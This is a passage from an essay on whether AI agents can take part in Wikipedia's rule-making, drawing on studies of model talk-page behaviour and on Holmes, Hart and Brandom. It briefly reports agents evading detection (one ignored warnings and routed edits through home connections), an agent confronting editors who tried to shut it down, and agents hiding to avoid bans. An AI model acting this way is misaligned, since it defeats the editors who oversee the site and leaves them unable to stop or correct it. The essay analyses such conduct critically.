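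Enforcing these rules depends on recognising agents. Lebleu considered it lucky that TomWikiAssist had operated openly, because agents that reveal themselves can expect a ban, which gives them a reason to stay hidden. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and routed its edits through home internet connections. It stopped without arguing, and they blocked it. The edits that the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to OpenAI's agents in October were mostly tests in sandboxes, practice pages that ordinary readers don't see, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). So TomWikiAssist may be unusual in having argued at all.

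### Models that seldom say no

A larger study suggests how models would behave in ordinary talk-page discussions. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) collected about 91,000 discussions from the German, English, Spanish, French and Italian Wikipedias. They tested four unnamed leading models on up to 5,000 discussions in each language. A model read the discussion so far and wrote the next comment in the role of the editor who had posted the real comment. Another model then labelled what the human and generated comments did, such as criticising an article, making a request, promising to do something or reacting negatively.

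Negative reactions made up 2 to 10 percentage points less of the models' labels than of people's. The models also avoided very positive language. They made more requests, by up to 18 points, and more promises, by up to 11, while people more often reported work they had already done. Differences between languages were small.

According to the paper's abstract, models overproduce references and suggestions. The detailed results support this for suggestions, if suggestions count as requests, but the use of references varied by model.

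Fucci and colleagues also gave the models information about the editor they were playing. A profile with details such as profession and gender made little difference to the mix of labels. Showing the models five to 20 of the editor's past comments helped most, but they still produced too few negative reactions.

The models criticised articles about as often as people did, but they expressed fewer negative reactions, which could be hostile remarks or plain rejections of a proposal. Wikipedia would benefit from less hostility, but it needs the rejections. An edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes it, so a participant who doesn't voice their doubts helps the edit stand.

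A simple calculation shows how much a small difference could matter. If each of *n* readers independently objects to a bad proposal with probability *p*, the chance that nobody objects is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With five readers and *p* = 0.3, the proposal passes unopposed 17 per cent of the time. If *p* falls to 0.2, that rises to 33 per cent. These values of *p* are invented, but the real effect could be worse if the readers are copies of one model, because they would tend to overlook the same faults.

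Objections also improve what a community decides. If everyone in the schools debate had politely welcomed the idea of separating for-profit schools from other private ones, Wikipedia might have adopted a distinction that editors couldn't apply.

Promises are less useful to a closer than reports of completed work, such as a search of local newspapers. The models in this test couldn't search anything, so any such report from them would have been false. An agent with tools might do better. The test also stopped after one comment, so it didn't show how a model would respond to a reply. TomWikiAssist was willing to confront people after an editor had tried to shut it down.

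### Coming back after a challenge

In a working discussion, people return to defend or correct what they wrote when someone questions it. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, measured how often this happens on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. They compared three weeks of posts from five Moltbook communities in early 2026 with comments from five Reddit communities on similar subjects. The Reddit comments date from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them. They found challenges by searching for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong", and counted as a "repair" any attempt to resolve the problem by clarifying, apologising, correcting the mistake or giving evidence.

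| | Reddit (%) | Moltbook (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Comments that answer another comment** | 66.3 | 6.4 |
| **Challenges that anyone answers** | 58.8 | 1.8 |
| **Challenges the original author returns to** | 40.9 | 1.2 |
| **Challenges followed by a repair, as judged by GPT-5.4** | 47.4 | 2.4 |
| **Challenges the original author returns to and repairs** | 34.4 | 0.4 |

The repair figures in the fourth row are higher than those for authors returning because GPT-5.4 sometimes counted repairs made by someone other than the author. The last row excludes these, leaving four repairs out of 1,005 challenges on Moltbook.

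The size of the gap is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the same exchanges, found repairs after only 22.2 per cent of the Reddit challenges and 1.5 per cent of the Moltbook ones. Only 22 per cent of the search phrases' matches on Moltbook were real challenges, compared with 66 per cent on Reddit. Correcting for this cuts the difference in how often anyone answered from about 33-fold to about 11-fold. People also direct at least some of what appears on Moltbook, so this isn't a clean comparison of agents with humans.

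The few agents that did return often made a proper repair, which suggests that ability wasn't the main problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four models, including GPT-5.4, by varying whether a model could see the challenge, whether it was notified, and whether it could reply more than once. Seeing the challenge usually mattered most. GPT-5.4 used words typical of a repair, such as "you're right" or "to clarify", in 40.9 per cent of its replies when it saw the challenge and in 7.8 per cent when it saw no text. The rate was 7.3 per cent when it saw a harmless comment of the same length instead, so the extra text alone didn't explain the difference.

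A model can't correct a mistake nobody has shown it, but its operator can fix this with ordinary software. An agent that edits Wikipedia should load new messages from its talk page before each edit and stop if one of them questions its work. An agent that never sees the objections would keep adding text and leave volunteers to clean up.

TomWikiAssist did see them, and it replied within a day or so, disclosing what it was and answering questions about its purpose. In the experiment with GPT-5.4, a phrase like "fair point" would have counted as a sign of repair. But the editors dealing with TomWikiAssist needed it to stop writing articles, and they needed its operator to come to the talk page and apply for approval.

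## Is predicting a community's rulings enough to take part in making them?

TomWikiAssist cited policies that didn't fit the dispute, and a better agent might avoid that. An agent that had studied Wikipedia's archives thoroughly enough to predict the outcome of every deletion debate correctly would seem to know the rules perfectly. According to one famous theory of law, there would be nothing more for it to know.

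### Law as prophecy

The theory comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897). Holmes observes that people pay lawyers to tell them when courts are likely to take their money or lock them up. He recommends studying law as a "bad man" would, who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to stay out of prison. This man needs only a forecast from his lawyer, and by law Holmes means "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". A duty to keep a contract then means only that you will have to pay damages if you break it. Holmes also uses prediction to explain which facts are relevant. A lawyer leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making the contract, because the court would rule the same way regardless.

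The perfect forecaster would be an excellent adviser of this kind. A public relations firm could ask it which sources to add to save an article about a client from deletion, even if the firm didn't care whether the client was notable. An honest editor could ask it which deletion proposals would fail, to avoid wasting other editors' time.

But Holmes was speaking to people who would advise clients, and he didn't think judges merely forecast. Somebody has to judge the worth of competing aims before anyone can predict that judgment. Later in the same lecture, Holmes says that "you can give any conclusion a logical form", and that behind the logic lies a judgment of this kind, often an unconscious one.

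### The closer's chair

Hart attacked the prediction theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In its opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, he pointed out that a judge who punishes someone treats the rule as a guide and the breach as the reason for the punishment. A spectator can treat the rule as a sign that punishment is likely, but that prediction doesn't help the judge, who has to decide whether to punish.

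The same difficulty arises if the perfect forecaster closes a debate itself. Whether it predicts "keep" or "delete", it can make the forecast correct by closing the debate that way, so forecasting gives it no way to choose. It could instead predict what a human closer would have decided. That would work for as long as people kept closing similar debates, but the agent would copy their mistakes along with their good decisions.

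Calling a decision a mistake requires a standard other than the decision itself. Hart explains this with a game in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a later chapter of the same book. Players without an official scorer keep score by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, a player who calls out the score is still applying the rule, not guessing what the scorer will say. The scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved, and the run will count, but recording it is still an error. A game in which the scorer could never be wrong would be a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

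Herostratus's criticism of how the schools discussion was closed assumes that Wikipedia isn't playing "scorer's discretion," a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. The closers' finding stood, but Herostratus argued that they had misread the discussion. An agent whose only standard was the predicted outcome couldn't have made that argument, because it could say only whether the closing matched its prediction.

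In ordinary editing, too, an accurate prediction of what will happen can differ from what the rules require. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, another chapter, Hart notes that one can say without contradiction that a man has a duty to report for military service but has bribed the court and will never suffer for staying away. Likewise, an unsourced accusation may sit unnoticed for years in a biography that nobody reads. The forecaster would rightly predict that it will survive, although the policy requires editors to remove it.

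Hart compares the pure forecaster to someone who has watched a traffic light long enough to know that cars usually stop when it turns red. This observer misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, an attitude Hart calls the internal point of view. He grants that the observer may learn enough to live among the drivers without trouble. He also accepts that when a rule's wording doesn't settle a case, a guarded prediction is often the best answer a lawyer can give. But good predictions usually depend on knowing that people follow a rule, as when we predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally. A perfect forecaster of how Wikipedia's discussions will be closed would therefore probably have to represent its rules in some way, though it could do so without accepting them.

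Accepting a rule may be simpler than it sounds. In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), Shapiro argues that many readers wrongly take Hart's term "internal point of view" to mean any insider's perspective, which would include that of Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only to avoid its penalties. On Shapiro's reading, people accept a rule if they intend to follow it, criticise others who break it, let others make such criticisms, and express all this in words like "ought" and "wrong". Their motive doesn't matter. Hart allowed for tradition, self-interest and the wish to fit in, and Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law just for the salary.

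So whether an agent could take the internal point of view depends on its settled dispositions, not on whether it has feelings about the rules. The evidence so far is unfavorable. Agents have named a certification rule and then recommended a supplier that broke it, and models have changed their verdicts when researchers rephrased the question, so their attitudes toward rules hardly seem settled. Better training might fix this, though, and Hart's account doesn't rule that out.

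### What a speaker takes on

People in a discussion also answer for what they say. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which an assertion is a commitment that other players can challenge. According to Brandom (2018), speakers have to know what they have committed themselves to, what would entitle them to it, and what is incompatible with it. *An I without a You?*, an essay on his work, explains that the other players keep score by attributing commitments and entitlements to the speaker, and that a practice needs this structure before its moves can count as assertions.

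Suppose an editor writes in a deletion debate that a school "has independent coverage in the Gazette". This commits the editor to the claim that the school did not write the piece. The editor would be entitled to claim independent coverage after reading the piece and checking who wrote it. If someone shows that the Gazette reprinted a press release word for word, the editor loses that entitlement and should withdraw the claim. If the editor's recommendation to keep the article had no other support, the editor should withdraw that too. The person who closes the debate reads it partly to see which claims editors are still entitled to make.

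A forecaster that says "This debate will end in keep" also makes a commitment, but only to a claim about what other editors will do. The press release would refute that claim only if it changed what those editors did. They could hold the forecaster to its forecasts, but the forecasts would give them no reason to think the school notable.

An agent that made claims about the school would need a record of them. Its operator can store its comments and load them before each reply, but the agent also has to treat them as binding. After losing the argument about the Gazette piece, it should revisit any other debate where it relied on that piece.

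An agent would also need a stable identity. If its operator installs a new model, the agent may lose the habits that earned editors' trust while keeping the same username. One model may also run behind twenty usernames, and editors who correct one of them would have to repeat the correction with the next.

Sanctions are harder to arrange for agents. The threat of a block influences human editors because they would lose something they value. An agent has nothing comparable to lose unless its developer or operator has made its behaviour depend on such consequences. Otherwise, a block stops the account but does little to deter the agent beforehand.

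The simplest solution is to make a person answerable for what the agent does, as Wikipedia does with its bot operators. But if the operator takes on every commitment, the agent is closer to a clerk who drafts letters for someone else to sign than to a participant in the rulings. The arrangement also fails if the operator hasn't read what the agent wrote and can't defend it.

### Does behaving like a participant make you one?

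Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that greater ability can't by itself make a language model a participant, because only people enforce the standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and a model's output has only the standing that people give it. The test of participation is therefore "not behavioral but positional". A speaker must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the consequences when they stop accepting its word. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue from responsibility. They hold that asserting something is an action, so only a moral agent can give reasons, and that most people who have considered the matter deny that machines are moral agents.

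A functionalist would reply that anything that reliably does what a participant does is a participant. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) also starts from Brandom but concludes that an AI system can belong among those who exchange reasons if it can play the game, however complex its neural network. Hart's discussion of chess gives this view some support. An adult who moves a piece correctly is following a rule, while a baby who pushes it to the same square isn't. The difference shows in what the adult would do next, such as citing the rule to justify the move if someone objected, so nobody has to look inside the adult's head to see it. Wikipedia's editors similarly know most of their colleagues only by a username and a history of comments.

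Such evidence can mislead. Hart imagines judges who decide on a hunch and then pick a rule that seems to fit, and language models are very good at justifying a decision after making it. He thought tests for such pretence could fail but needn't always fail. For an agent, a long record of withdrawing claims even when this set back its own task would be better evidence than fluent explanations, however many it gave.

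Fenoglio's argument has a different weakness, because if participation is a position and not an ability, a community might be able to grant it to an agent. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so. A wiki could register an agent under one permanent name, publish its record, require a new review whenever its model changes, and withdraw its privileges after repeated errors. A functionalist would call that agent a participant. Fenoglio needn't agree, but would have to explain which part of the position was still missing. Today's agents mostly lack these arrangements, so both sides have reason to doubt that current agents participate fully.

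### A community may still say no

Passing every test of ability wouldn't give an agent the right to decide anything. Hart distinguishes rules about conduct from "rules of adjudication", which determine who may settle disputes and how. A spectator at a cricket match may keep score better than the official scorer, but only the official score counts. Wikipedia already excludes some capable people on this basis, since an editor who argued in a discussion shouldn't close it, even if they would have been fair.

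Holmes's lecture suggests a reason to care who decides. He says that where competing aims can't be measured against each other, a decision can only embody "the preference of a given body in a given time and place". The schools debate was partly such a case, because editors had to weigh the risk of promotion against bias towards schools with online coverage. If a decision expresses what a community wants, the decider's membership of that community matters as well as their skill.

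A more practical concern is that agents could take up too much of volunteers' time. An agent can write a long argument in seconds, but anyone who wants to answer it has to read it first. An hour spent explaining things to a human newcomer who argues badly may produce a useful colleague, while an hour spent on an agent may achieve nothing if its operator doesn't save the lesson.

Numbers are a problem too. Closers are supposed to weigh arguments, but they notice how many people make them. The schools debate was so close that four copies of one model could have changed which side was larger, without adding four independent opinions. If the opinions of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* copies are worth about

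*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voices, in the sense that their average is about as reliable as the average of that many independent judgments. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) would be worth 1.2. People who read the same newspapers are correlated as well, but one person can't easily become ten overnight.

However, many communities don't have enough people. Many requests for comment on the English Wikipedia lapse, and few people close deletion discussions on the Chinese one. An agent that reads many languages might also find the South Asian newspaper reports that participants in the schools debate feared Western editors would miss, and editors shouldn't ignore a genuine report just because a machine found it.

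In a large community, though, a person can check an agent's report and cite it, so editors get the evidence without giving the agent a say in the decision. A wiki with three active editors may have nobody free to do that. Such a wiki has the most to gain from agents that take part fully, but agents could also most easily outnumber the people there and settle the rules among themselves. The case for letting agents take part is therefore strongest for work that is easy to check and undo, such as repairing links, and much weaker for decisions about what a rule means.

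### One reading becomes the precedent

Some of the danger comes from ambiguity collapse, in which a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an Iowa school district that asked ChatGPT in 2023 which library books depicted "sex acts", because a new law prohibited such books. The district needed to know why the Bible is a borderline case, but a plain yes or no hides that it is one.

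They also argue that vagueness can hold a group together, as when diplomats draft a loose clause that rival governments can all sign. "Significant coverage" may do this on Wikipedia. Editors who want many articles and editors who want few can share the guideline because neither side has had to accept the other's threshold. If agents consistently read the phrase as three full-length articles in national newspapers, they would decide the dispute for one side.

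Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples, so it can't show how often this happens or how much harm it does. A newcomer might even welcome a clear threshold. But a preference built into a model may go unnoticed, even by its operator.

Courts have ways to avoid settling too much. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe judges who rule only on the dispute before them, or decline to rule while a public argument is still developing. Wikipedia editors can similarly leave a question open by closing a discussion as "no consensus". Training tends to push models towards a confident answer, so they may choose "no consensus" too rarely.

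The problem grows if agents learn from one another's decisions. Suppose closers disagree about whether local newspapers alone are enough, and 60 per cent of their closings say yes. Agents then take over. Each agent looks at 15 closings drawn at random from the previous round and follows the majority. If a share *p* of the previous round said yes, the share in the next round will be the probability that at least eight of the 15 did:

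Σ C(15, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 8 to 15

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* closings from 15. Starting from 60 per cent, the share rises to 79 per cent after one round and over 99 per cent after two. A real disagreement has vanished, and nobody has offered a new argument. Later agents would find what looked like an overwhelming precedent.

A real archive would change more slowly, because the human decisions would remain in it and editors could object. An operator could also label closings written by agents and exclude them from later searches, if the agents had identified themselves. But decisions that nobody challenges can gain authority. Hart describes English courts that claimed a power over their own precedents and only afterwards had that claim accepted, commenting that "all that succeeds is success". The same could happen on Wikipedia, because its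 policies mostly record what editors already do.

### How people learn the rules

Human newcomers usually begin taking part in these decisions gradually. Bryant, Forte and Bruckman described in 2005 how people become Wikipedia editors through small tasks and correction. Researchers call this legitimate peripheral participation, in which beginners do minor but real work for a community and take on a more central role as others come to trust the results. Someone might fix spelling, then add a source, have an edit reverted, ask why, and join a deletion debate months later. By then the newcomer has some of the experience that Fish thought no written rule could replace.

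Language models can disrupt this path for people. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their interviews that models make it easier to start editing but harder to do it well. A beginner who once would have corrected a date can now generate several paragraphs, and then has to judge whether they are neutral and well sourced, which is work for an experienced editor. The beginner skips the small tasks that would have taught that judgment, and other editors reject the result.

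Agents that do the small tasks themselves could also leave people fewer to learn from. They may drive people away, too. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which anti-vandalism bots discouraged newcomers by reverting well-meant edits that looked suspicious.

An agent could follow a similar apprenticeship, making a few minor edits at first and getting more freedom after a good record. This would let editors see how it reacts to correction. But unlike a person, an agent carries a lesson from one discussion into the next only if someone has built it to, and a replacement model may need to learn the lesson again. The editors who correct agents would also need successors, and if agents handled all the easy work, there might eventually be nobody experienced enough to supervise them.

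### Leaving the decision to people

Finding precedents is probably the safest substantial role for an agent. It can search thousands of old debates and return links for an editor to read. The editor will find it harder to check what the agent left out, so the agent should search separately for cases that went each way and for any later discussion that changed the rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest asking a model whether a new case is more like an allowed example or a prohibited one, and why. A Wikipedia editor could use the answer to find the important difference, then argue about it themselves.

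Models' inconsistency can help identify borderline cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal for content moderation in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the policy's writers, because the wording may be unclear. This would catch some borderline cases before an agent acted on them, but it would miss those where the model reaches the same one-sided verdict under every paraphrase. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that a case is easy.

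Drafting arguments is riskier. A model could list the best points for both sides of a debate about a school, including objections its user would rather not hear. Under Wikipedia's current guidance, editors should not have a model write their comments, and Brandom's account suggests a sensible reason. An editor who posts a claim about the Gazette has to be ready to defend or withdraw it, which is difficult without having read the Gazette. Editors can avoid most of the problem by using the list to prepare and then writing the comment themselves.

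A closer who starts from an agent's draft may come to see the discussion as the draft presents it, and correct only the details. It would probably be better for the closer to read the debate and reach a view first, then have the agent look for arguments that the closing statement doesn't address. The perfect forecaster could help before a discussion begins by privately telling an editor that a proposal is likely to fail and which objections to expect, much as Holmes's lawyer advises a client. If it published the forecast during the debate, some editors might give up or side with the expected winner, which would help make the forecast come true.
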